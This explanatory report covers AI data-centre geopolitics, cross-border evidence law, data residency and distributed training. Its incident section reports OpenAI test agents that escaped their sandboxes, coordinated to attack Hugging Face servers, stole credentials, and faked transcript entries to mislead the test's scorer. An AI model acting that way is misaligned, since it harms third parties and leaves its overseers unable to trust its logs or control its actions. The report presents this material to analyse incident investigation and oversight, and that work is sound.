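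The UAE is reconsidering its plans for a G42-led, five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened the campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The first phase will probably go ahead there with extra protection, but the government may spread the rest of the project across the country. Officials are considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, interceptors, jamming equipment and backup cooling. They may put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

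These measures all have limits. An underground data center still has to shed its heat, nearly a gigawatt for a one-gigawatt site, so some cooling equipment must remain exposed. Spreading the chips across more sites means one strike destroys fewer of them, but it makes large training runs harder and leaves more sites to guard. Air defenses can stop most drones and still miss some. If Iran launched 2,000 drones and the UAE intercepted 99%, 20 would get through.

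Brookings doubts that hardening can reliably protect a data center from sustained attacks by cheap drones, or from attacks on its power supply. A data center could also survive a war intact but lose its network connections. According to Kahn, 17 undersea cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa.

For a service that only runs finished models, spare capacity in a distant country may be a better use of money than reinforcing the data center, because the service can keep running if the building is destroyed. Reinforcement makes more sense for a training cluster, which is harder to replace.

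### Pressure from the host government

A host state has many ways to influence a data center without sending in soldiers.

| Means | What the host could do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Delay an expansion or find violations | Investors may avoid the country |
| Power | Ration electricity or raise its price | Generators can cover short cuts |
| Visas | Refuse entry to foreign engineers or make them leave | Administrators abroad can do some of the work |
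| Customs | Prevent the chips from leaving | Suppliers can withhold repairs and updates |
| Seizure | Take over the building and machines | The host may get no more chips, and the weights may be encrypted |

A host government's control over electricity is especially important. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). This helps companies build quickly in the UAE, but the same officials could later put a company's data center last in line for power.

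The study estimates that a 100-megawatt data center with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A three-month power cut could therefore cost the owner:

3 × $200 million = $600 million

The owner could threaten to leave, but that would be expensive too. Servers and other computing equipment make up about 80% of a data center's cost, and the owner could in principle ship them elsewhere. But a new American data center takes about two years from approval to operation, and companies replace their chips every three to six years. Unless another building was ready, the chips would spend a third to two-thirds of their useful lives in storage.

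The host might not let the chips leave the country at all. After Western countries imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022, Russia kept more than 400 airliners that its airlines had leased from foreign companies. The owners had valid contracts but couldn't collect the planes, and many spent years in court with their insurers.

A host country that seized American chips would have something to lose too. It could not expect to receive more, and the ones it had would gradually fail or become obsolete. Gulf states have also spent years presenting themselves as safe places to invest. Open seizure therefore seems unlikely except in a severe crisis. Slow permits or occasional power shortages are more plausible, partly because the host can deny applying pressure.

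A host gains more influence as its share of the world's compute grows. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this to the power of oil producers in OPEC, and argue that even a country or bloc with a single-digit share could do real harm by credibly threatening to take that compute offline. Marks writes in *The Landlord Question* that Saudi Arabia is considering a compute exchange partly modeled on OPEC. The repealed AI Diffusion Rule would have limited such concentration by capping how much of its compute an American cloud company could put in one middle-tier country.

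### The case for building in the Gulf

Companies look abroad mainly because they have trouble getting electricity and permission to build at home. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a recent Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, and an estimate that grid problems could delay about a fifth of planned data centers worldwide.

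Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries and found that a one-year delay in the United States would cut the project's value of roughly $10 billion by about $550 million, more than if electricity prices doubled. They put the typical time from approval to first operation at 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany.

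The Gulf states also offer cheap energy and government investment funds that can pay for much of the construction. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the region as increasingly "indispensable" to AI's expansion.

But the war has weakened the financial case. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared the value of a data center in the UAE with one in the United States under three sets of assumptions.

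| Scenario | Construction delay | Rise in costs other than computing equipment | Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital costs | UAE compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% better |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% worse |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% worse |

These results may be too favorable to the UAE. The study cites an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose to 5% of the amount covered, five to ten times the rates in the scenarios. Prices could fall after the war, and an owner might insure only part of the site, but full coverage at 5% would make the UAE much less competitive.

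Companies also seem hesitant. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus but had not signed a lease by September, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. OpenAI told Reuters it was making good progress in the UAE.

### Building with allies or at home

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to work with the Gulf states but not depend on them. They worry about the region's wars and about Gulf governments' ties to China and interest in using AI for surveillance. They also doubt that the Gulf has enough electricity. The Gulf states generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States, and AI data centers could need hundreds of terawatt-hours a year by 2030.

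They propose a loose coalition of democracies instead. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has a cool climate and renewable energy, and Australia has space for solar farms. Spreading data centers among these countries would also prevent any single war or government from disabling too many of them.

The main difficulty is that many allies build slowly. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses. Phillips-Robins and colleagues answer that countries can speed up permits and grid connections, and point out that Finland already builds fairly quickly. Sites in democracies can also be vulnerable to attack. South Korea's data centers, for example, are within range of North Korean missiles.

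In *Data Centers 101*, NetChoice, an American trade association for technology companies, goes further and calls for the whole AI industry to build in the United States. It argues that American law requires due process before the government can seize a data center, and that domestic sites leave no foreign government with leverage. This is a good argument against building in China, NetChoice's main comparison, but a weaker one against building in Canada or Norway, where courts also protect property. The argument also matters less to a French or Japanese developer, for whom the United States is a foreign host.

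Building only at home would not solve the power shortage. American data centers also depend on foreign equipment. According to AGSI, imports met 71% of US demand for large power transformers in 2023. Some foreign customers, such as banks subject to data residency rules, need computing capacity in their own countries.

### Whether refused partners would turn to China

Supporters of building in the Gulf warn that if the United States refuses to supply its partners, those partners will buy from China. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, according to The Straits Times. A refusal could end that commitment, and the United States would also lose its influence over how the data centers are run.

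*Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, a 2025 article reposted by LCRS Politica, replies that China can't yet make enough advanced chips to offer the Gulf a comparable deal. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's AI chip production will be only 1% to 2% of American production in 2026. Chinese developers have also tried to rent Nvidia chips abroad, which suggests that China has few advanced chips to spare.

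The threat is therefore weak for the largest training clusters. It is more plausible for inference, which needs fewer and less powerful chips, and could become stronger if Chinese chip production grows. Partners also have options besides China. France and the UAE are planning a joint data center project worth more than $30 billion, although it would probably still need American chips.

The same 2025 article argues that every chip sold to the Gulf is one an American company can't buy. That holds only if the American company has the electricity to run the chip. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that the company's biggest problem is power rather than a surplus of compute.

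### Deciding by workload

Brookings wants the United States to decide separately for each workload whether it can run abroad, instead of accepting or rejecting foreign sites in general. It began a nine-month project on the question in August 2026 and has not yet proposed detailed answers. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google has a commercial interest in the outcome.

In the Gulf, a developer might reasonably serve an older model to local users, because it could serve them from another region if a war or a dispute with the government closed the data center. Training the next model there would be riskier, because the training cluster could take years to replace. Brookings is also concerned about inference for research, in which a developer runs models to help build better ones.

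Operators often can't tell what their customers' chips are doing, so a developer could start using an inference site for training or research without the operator knowing. The conditions would need a contract or license that required reports on each site's work, and some way to check those reports.

### Remote sites as a form of deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that some vulnerability in data centers could be useful, whereas most of this debate assumes that they should be hard to attack. In a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, countries might fear that a rival close to succeeding would dominate them or lose control of the system. They could respond with cyberattacks on the rival's project and, if those failed, with physical attacks on its data centers or power plants.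 Knowing this, each country might hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

They recommend building large data centers far from cities, so that a rival could destroy a dangerous project while killing fewer people. "Remote" here means far from people rather than overseas, so a site in an empty part of Texas would qualify. An attack on an overseas site would also draw in the host state and might kill its citizens.

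One objection is that a less deadly attack is easier to order. A government might strike a remote data center over a suspicion that would never persuade it to bomb a city, and the other side might still retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want countries to reduce this danger by agreeing on a ladder of escalation, but the countries would have to do so before a crisis.

Rivals would also have to know what to attack. Satellites can reveal a large data center but not whether it is training a dangerous model or serving a chatbot. Destroying the building would not destroy copies of the model's weights elsewhere, and the developer might continue the project on rented chips. The attack could still cause a long delay if the project needed a cluster too large to replace quickly.

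The Iranian strikes show that drones can disable data centers for months. They are much weaker evidence about deterrence, because Iran was retaliating in a war and was not trying to stop a dangerous AI project. The UAE's reaction is also a problem for the theory of deterrence. After the strikes, it began planning to bury, disperse and defend its data centers. If the leading AI powers did the same, their rivals would find it harder to threaten sabotage.

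## Investigating an incident when the evidence is in another country

After an AI system causes harm, investigators have to work out what happened, identify the model and the company behind it, preserve the records, obtain copies, check that they are genuine and share the findings with others at risk. National borders cause the most trouble when a company won't hand over its records voluntarily. But investigators first have to know which company to ask, and after an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 it took them a week to find out.

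### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and the other was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the test's 898 tasks remain unsolved by any of its models.

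Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found flaws in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and used it to reach the internet and leave each other messages. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later studied the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says these agents were looking for the answers to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

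| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. On-call staff advise that the test can continue. |
| July 5 to 7 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of Artifactory. It rebuilds the program and resumes testing. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, steal credentials and download four private code repositories. |
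| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its own data. |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests. |
| July 20 | The two companies compare records and trace the attack to OpenAI's agents. |
| July 21 | OpenAI informs the public. |

Hugging Face closed the flaws and removed the intruders before anyone knew where the intrusion came from. Its defenses may not fully explain why the intrusion stopped, because METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12 for unknown reasons.

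### Whether borders delayed the identification

OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the attack seven days after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Neither company mentions a legal obstacle. Both are headquartered in the United States, and they compared their records on July 20 without a court order. The agents had stolen credentials from servers in four cloud regions, but Hugging Face ran those servers and could read the logs itself.

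OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records almost by accident, and neither company's records meant much without the other's. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected, and learned that they were already revoked. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an account that the agents had used to store files on a third company's service.

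The agents were hard to identify because they signed in with real users' credentials, which they had found online. They also sent commands through a public dataset and routed traffic through other companies' services. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it did not know which model the attacker had used, or even whether it was a commercial model or one with published weights.

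Developers could add an identifying mark to their agents' internet traffic. That would help with agents that use approved connections, but these agents had bypassed them. More simply, every developer that runs hacking tests could search its own logs whenever a victim publishes details of an attack. If, on July 17, OpenAI had searched its outgoing traffic for connections to Hugging Face, it might have found the source three days earlier.

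OpenAI missed larger opportunities before the attack began. It acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it designed that monitoring knowing what to look for.

The delay therefore came from poor detection and missing identification. Borders could have mattered if the source had been a foreign developer that refused to answer questions.

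### Preserving the evidence before it disappears

Several companies may hold parts of the evidence, and most of them delete it on a schedule.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who usually holds it | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What users asked and what the model answered | The developer, or a customer that runs its own copy | Often 30 days or less |
| Agent actions and reasoning | Which commands an agent ran, and its stated reasons | The company running the agent | As long as that company chooses |
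| Access logs | Who signed in, when and from where | The cloud operator, the tenant and the victim | Often months |
| Network records | Which machines exchanged data | The operator or the tenant | Nothing may exist unless someone turned on recording |
| Machine images | The programs and files on a server | The tenant, sometimes the operator | Until someone rebuilds the machine |
| Weights | Exactly which version of the model was running | The developer | Until the developer deletes that version |

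Log retention periods vary widely. AWS shows customers the past 90 days of administrative events by default, while Google Cloud keeps its main administrative logs for 400 days. Some business customers pay AI developers to store no prompts or outputs, which protects confidential information but leaves investigators with no record of either. The EU's AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but it has no similar rule for general-purpose models.

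Repairs can also destroy evidence. Wiping an infected server removes the intruder but deletes the intruder's programs too, and turning the server off erases its memory. In early July, OpenAI kept the storage from its compromised Artifactory system before rebuilding the system. Copying every machine before repairing it would preserve more evidence, but it would give the intruders more time.

Investigators also need the exact version of the model, because a later version may behave differently. OpenAI moved the internal model's weights to restricted storage and later stopped all training and inference with the model. Investigators in another country may never get a copy because the weights are valuable, but they could visit the developer's offices or ask the developer to run tests for them.

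Good security can reduce what the operator is able to tell investigators. If a tenant uses confidential computing, the operator can say which machines the tenant rented but not what happened inside them.

### Treaty requests and the Microsoft Ireland case

When a company refuses to provide records stored abroad, police have traditionally used a mutual legal assistance treaty. They ask their own government to send a request to the other country's government, whose courts can order the company to comply. Officials in both countries check the request, and the process takes about 10 months on average, according to a European Commission figure cited in HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today*.

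American investigators tried to avoid this process in December 2013, when a US judge issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug case. Microsoft handed over account information stored in the United States but refused to provide the emails, which were on servers in Dublin. It argued that the US government should ask Ireland for them. The Irish government told the court that it would consider a treaty request as quickly as possible.

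In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft because Congress had not authorized warrants of this kind for data stored abroad. Microsoft chose where to store an account's emails based largely on the country the customer claimed to live in, so an American suspect could have put emails beyond the reach of such a warrant by claiming to live in Ireland.

Congress removed this protection in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The CLOUD Act requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. The government obtained a new warrant for the emails, and the Supreme Court dismissed the old case.

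The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements under which foreign police can send orders directly to American providers. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. British police investigating an AI agent's attack on a bank could order an American cloud company to provide its logs, as long as the crime was serious and the police weren't targeting an American. But the act doesn't require providers to decrypt data, so if the customer holds the keys, the police may get only files they can't read.

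### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

The EU's new rules for obtaining electronic evidence began to apply on August 18, 2026 in every member state except Denmark, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. Judicial authorities in one member state can now send an order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. The provider has 10 days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency such as an imminent threat to someone's life. A European Investigation Order, the older procedure between EU countries, can take up to 120 days.

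Authorities can also order a provider to preserve data for 60 days, extendable by 30 days, while they prepare a request for it. This is especially useful for AI incidents, since providers may delete prompts and outputs within a month.

ComplexDiscovery's *Seven Days Out* explains that the EU's e-Evidence rules require providers to produce data when ordered, wherever it is stored. Clifford Chance's *EU e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* (2026) adds that the rules cover any company that offers services in the EU, even if it has no servers there and isn't incorporated there. A French judge could therefore order an American cloud company with European customers to produce logs from its data center in Johor.

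Several limits matter for AI incidents:

- Sensitive data has stronger protection. A judge generally has to approve orders for the content of messages or for traffic data, which shows who communicated and when. These orders are mostly limited to crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years.
- If a cloud operator stores data for a business customer, authorities normally have to ask the customer first. They can go to the operator if they can't identify the customer or if asking the customer could harm the investigation.
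- The rules concern data from services that companies offer to users. They probably wouldn't cover a developer's internal test records, which were the most important evidence in the Hugging Face attack.

The system may also start slowly. A related law requires providers to name an office or representative to receive the orders. In March 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not fully adopted that law, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026).

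### Two treaties that could widen access

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty with about 80 members, requires each member to be able to preserve electronic data quickly at another's request and to have a contact available at all hours. A second protocol, which opened for signature in 2022, would let authorities ask providers in other member countries directly for subscriber information, such as a customer's name and address. It needs five ratifications to take effect, and at the end of 2024 it had two, from Japan and Serbia.

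The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, could eventually include many countries outside the Budapest system. It provides for sharing electronic evidence of serious crimes, including those that don't involve hacking. About 70 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but it needs 40 ratifications to take effect and was still far short at the end of 2025. Human rights groups and technology companies warn that authoritarian governments could use it to obtain data about critics.

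| Route | Who receives the request | Usual time or deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | The other country's government | About 10 months | In use |
| European Investigation Order | Authorities in another EU state | Up to 120 days | In use |
| EU production order | The provider | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | In use since August 2026 |
| US order for data abroad | A provider under US jurisdiction | Set in the order | In use since 2018 |
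| Budapest second protocol | The provider, for subscriber information | 30 days before authorities can seek enforcement | Two of five ratifications at the end of 2024 |
| UN cybercrime convention | The other country's government | No general deadline | Far short of 40 ratifications at the end of 2025 |

### King v. OVH and storage abroad as a shield

In April 2024 Canadian police obtained a court order against OVHcloud, a French cloud company, and its Canadian subsidiary. The police wanted subscriber information and metadata linked to four internet addresses on servers in France, Britain and Australia. The order did not cover the content of any messages.

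OVHcloud refused because a French law prohibits companies from giving certain information to foreign authorities outside official channels. Those responsible could face up to six months in prison and a fine of up to €90,000, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*. The company had already preserved the data, and the French justice ministry had promised to process a treaty request quickly.

The Canadian judge nevertheless upheld the order in September 2025. She found that the French parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, partly because OVHcloud had data centers there and presented itself as a single global business. She considered prosecution in France unlikely and the treaty process optional.

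*What digital sovereignty?* (privacylawyer.ca, 2025), by a Canadian lawyer, strongly criticizes the ruling. The idea of a virtual presence comes from a 2018 case about Craigslist, an advertising website that had already said it would provide the data if it received an order. The lawyer considers that case a weak precedent because OVHcloud's French parent rejected Canada's authority from the start. The lawyer also objects that the judge treated the subsidiary's past help with a German internet address as evidence that it controlled the parent's data.

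OVHcloud asked a higher court to review the decision. OVHcloud (2026) confirmed on July 31 that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply and with obstruction of justice. By then the order was more than 27 months old, whereas a treaty request takes 10 months on average. The company says France would process a request within weeks. The direct route has therefore been slower in this case, although later orders could be faster if Canada wins.

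Storing the data in Europe did not stop a Canadian court from demanding it. OVHcloud was better protected by having a French parent company that risked punishment in France. Microsoft France was in nearly the opposite position. Its data was in France but its parent was American, and it could not promise the French Senate protection from US authorities. The two cases suggest that storing data abroad does little to protect a company with a parent, staff or valuable business in the country that wants the data. It works better for a company that can do without ever doing business there.

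OVHcloud argues that the law of the place where data is stored should govern it, but the EU's own rules now depart from that principle. A French judge can order a Canadian provider with European customers to hand over data stored in Toronto, much as the Canadian judge ordered OVHcloud to hand over data stored in France. The provider can object that Canadian law forbids this, and a French court would then weigh the conflict.

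### One incident with the logs in three places

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers in Lyon on day 0. The hospital notices on day 3 and traces the attack to a small cloud company on day 7. French authorities act on day 8. The cloud company deletes its logs after 30 days and operates only in the country where it stores them.

| Step | France | Finland | A state with no agreement |
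|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the logs | Day 8 | Day 8 | Only if the company agrees |
| Obtain the logs | Day 8 or soon after | Day 18, or day 8 in an emergency | Around day 308, if ever |
| Do the logs still exist? | Yes | Yes | Not if the company deleted them on day 30 |

The last column uses the 10-month average for treaty requests:

8 + 300 = day 308

Without a treaty, the request would probably take even longer, and the other government could simply refuse. The company might still help voluntarily, especially if its own customers were in danger.

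If the company in the third country also served customers in the EU, the 10-day deadline would apply to it too, wherever its servers were. The authorities might still struggle to enforce the order, but the company would risk fines and the loss of its European business if it refused.

A chain of intermediaries could defeat even the fast procedure. Suppose the attacker passed through four cloud companies in different EU countries, and each company's logs identified only the next. If every company took the full 10 days to reply, the authorities would learn the fourth company's name on:

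8 + (3 × 10) = day 38

That company would have deleted its logs eight days earlier. The authorities couldn't have ordered it to preserve the logs, because they didn't know the company was involved. Shorter deadlines or longer retention would help, but keeping everyone's prompts and outputs for longer would leave more private data for a hacker to steal.

### What a safety regulator could use instead

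Most of these procedures are for criminal cases. Under the EU rules, for example, judicial authorities issue the orders in criminal proceedings, as EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings* explains. But an AI incident may involve an accident or a badly designed test, with no clear crime. An AI institute investigating one could not use an EU production order or a US warrant.

Regulators can instead require developers to report incidents. Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York apply wherever the chips are. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice suggests a first report within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and asks developers to keep incident records for at least five years. California requires developers to report critical safety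 incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours.

The usefulness of reporting requirements depends on which incidents they cover. The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act names the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI might not have had to report the attack.

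A report also contains only what the company has found and chosen to include. To check it, a regulator needs the underlying records. The European Commission can demand information from developers under the AI Act, but many AI institutes have no such power and rely on voluntary agreements. Governments could give these institutes access through contracts. A government that buys AI services could require the developer to preserve logs after an incident, let named investigators examine them, and get its cloud operators to agree to the same terms.

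Aviation has a more developed system. Under international rules, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries where the plane was registered, designed and built can each send a representative, as can the operator's country. The investigation aims to prevent more accidents and is separate from any decision about blame. A similar system for AI could include the country where the harm occurred, the country hosting the computers, and the home countries of the developer and operator. Choosing which country should lead would be harder, because one model can cause harm in many countries at once.

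### Checking that the records are genuine

The METR and Redwood investigation shows how much outsiders can learn when a developer cooperates. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days in late July and August. They studied the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

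The researchers had to check whether OpenAI had given them enough of the evidence. They chose 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Most transcripts still lacked small parts of the agents' activity.

Some records were false because the agents, believing the test's scorer would read their transcripts, developed a way to run one command while appearing to run another. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries, all small and easy to spot. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records.

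The message board could have been altered too. OpenAI copied it on July 20, a day after agents had gained enough control of its systems to edit or delete messages. METR thinks major changes are unlikely but can't rule them out.

Investigators can protect a record by calculating a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and giving it to someone outside the company. The hash can't show that the record was accurate to begin with, so independent records are better evidence. OpenAI could be confident about the source on July 20 because the same credentials, server name and account appeared in both companies' investigations. An agent or a dishonest employee would have had to change both sets of records to hide the connection. Records held in different countries by different companies can therefore slow an investigation but make its findings more reliable.

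The amount of evidence was a further problem. METR's researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, even though agents using that model had taken part in the attack. They found many errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Commercial models refused to analyze Hugging Face's 17,000 recorded events because the requests looked like hacking attempts, so the company used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines. This also kept stolen credentials from leaving its systems. An investigator who sends logs to a commercial AI service may also be sending them to another country.

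OpenAI also set the dates METR's report would cover and could remove any non-public information before publication. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR did not examine how OpenAI investigated or responded to the attack, so the account of what OpenAI knew in June and early July, and why it didn't act sooner, comes mainly from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. It also suggests retraining models without parts of that data to see whether their behavior changes.

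### Sharing warnings across borders

Investigators can share warnings faster than legal evidence because warnings require much less information. To match their investigations, OpenAI and Hugging Face needed only a few credentials, a server name and an account name, and neither had to share customers' conversations or a model's weights. National cybersecurity teams already exchange similar details about ordinary attacks, usually without a treaty request.

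After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel could be useful if, for example, an American developer's AI agents attacked a Chinese hospital. Chinese officials could send the addresses the attack came from and ask whether an American company recognized them. The US government would then have to know which developers to contact and get a quick answer from them. If the developer refused to share its logs, the channel wouldn't give China any right to them.

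Both governments would also have reasons to withhold information. A warning might reveal an unreleased model's abilities or a software flaw that the other country's hackers could use. A government could also use a false report as a pretext to ask about a rival's research. The two governments could reduce these risks by agreeing in advance on a short list of details to exchange, such as addresses, times and stolen account names, and by leaving out the methods of attack until someone had fixed the flaw.

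Evidence from a criminal case may be harder to share. Countries that provide records under a legal assistance treaty often allow them to be used only in the case named in the request. Police in Lyon might therefore have the logs that show how an agent attacked one hospital but need Finland's permission to give them to an AI regulator trying to protect others. The police could ask for that permission in their original request.

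## Workloads spread across sites, and data centers in orbit

Each request a customer sends to a hosted model can run in a different country, and a training run can take place in several countries at once. Some companies have also put AI chips in orbit, where no state has territory.

### How a request reaches a region

A customer's software sends each request to an internet address that belongs to the developer or a cloud company. A server there checks the customer's key and passes the request to routing software, which chooses a region with spare capacity. The model runs in that region, and the answer goes back to the customer's software.

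AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland* explains the choices for customers in Zurich who use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon. With the "EU" option, AWS may run a request in Switzerland, Sweden, France, Italy, Spain, Ireland or Germany. Leaving Zurich typically adds 5 to 29 milliseconds. A sample log entry shows a request from Zurich that ran in Spain. AWS never changes the list of regions behind an EU option after creating it. With the "global" option, a request can go to any of AWS's commercial regions, and the list grows as AWS opens new ones.

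Customers who buy directly from Anthropic can control where each request is processed with a setting called inference_geo. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, its value can be "us", which runs the model only in the United States, or "global", the default. US-only processing costs 10% more on recent models. A company can block "global" for a whole team, so that any request that specifies it returns an error. The setting has no European value, but a European customer can get a similar limit by buying Claude through AWS.

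Some providers treat the region only as a preference. Telnyx normally uses the chips nearest to the address a customer calls, but during an outage it sends requests to another region "rather than failing". A strict limit can prevent customers from switching regions when one fails. For example, banks in the Gulf couldn't legally move their data out of a damaged region.

### What a regional limit covers

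A limit on where a model runs usually doesn't cover everything that happens to the data. The table is based on Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?*, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* and AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*.

| | Anthropic, US only | OpenAI, Europe | AWS, EU option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | United States | Europe | The listed European regions |
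| Where prompts and answers are stored | United States | Europe | The region the customer called |
| Main exceptions | Safety reviews, support and incident response may happen in other countries | Sign-in, routing and extracting text from uploaded files may happen elsewhere | Data kept to detect abuse stays in the region that ran the model |

AWS's blog post for Swiss customers says prompts and answers exist only in memory in the region that runs the model. AWS's technical documentation mentions an exception for abuse detection, so a customer who relied on the blog post could be wrong about where some data is.

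Storage and processing can also be in different countries. OpenAI lets developers store data in ten regions but runs models on request in only three of them: the United States, Europe and the UAE. A Japanese company can therefore keep its stored conversations in Japan while a model processes them abroad. According to OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*, safety and abuse-monitoring data stays in the United States even if a business customer picks another region. An investigator looking into that customer's misuse of the model might find the most useful records in the United States.

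None of these settings restricts where the provider's administrators work, and an American provider is still subject to American law when a customer chooses Europe. The settings also don't cover outside services that a model uses. Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* gives Slack and Google Drive as examples, because both process data on their own servers. An AI agent whose model runs only in Texas can still act through machines in many other countries.

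Customers can check some of this themselves. Anthropic includes a field with each answer that shows where the model ran, and AWS records the region in the customer's log. AWS keeps that log in the region the customer called, so an investigator doesn't have to search all seven countries. OpenAI's workspace settings are weaker evidence because they show the region the customer chose, not where a particular request ran.

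All of these records come from the provider. A customer can't verify them by timing the answers, because a language model often takes a few hundred milliseconds to begin replying. At 100 kilometers of distance per millisecond of delay, an answer that starts after 200 milliseconds could have come from:

200 × 100 = 20,000 kilometers away

No two places on Earth are much farther apart than that. For stronger evidence, the customer would need remote attestation from a server whose location someone had verified, or an auditor who could compare the provider's routing records with its machines.

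### Training at several sites

In ordinary training, all the copies of a model combine their adjustments after every step. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that needs much less communication:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its copy separately for many steps, using its own share of the data.
3. Each site calculates how much its weights have changed and sends the result to the others or to a coordinator.
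4. Software averages the changes and uses the average to update the shared weights.
5. Every site receives the new weights and starts the next round.

If W is the shared set of weights at the start of a round, and W₁ to W₈ are the weights at eight sites at the end, the average change is:

[(W − W₁) + (W − W₂) + … + (W − W₈)] ÷ 8

The copies drift apart between updates, which can make the training less effective.

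Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a related method to train a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. At four bytes per weight, a full update would be:

72 billion × 4 bytes = 288 gigabytes

Participants sent an update only once every 30 steps. They also divided the changes into blocks of 4,096, sent only the 64 largest in each block and saved the rest for later rounds. Each number they sent took up 14 bits, including its position in the block, compared with 32 bits for each of the 4,096 original numbers. This made the update 146 times smaller, or about 2 gigabytes. Together, the two measures reduced the data each participant sent by a factor of:

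30 × 146 = 4,380

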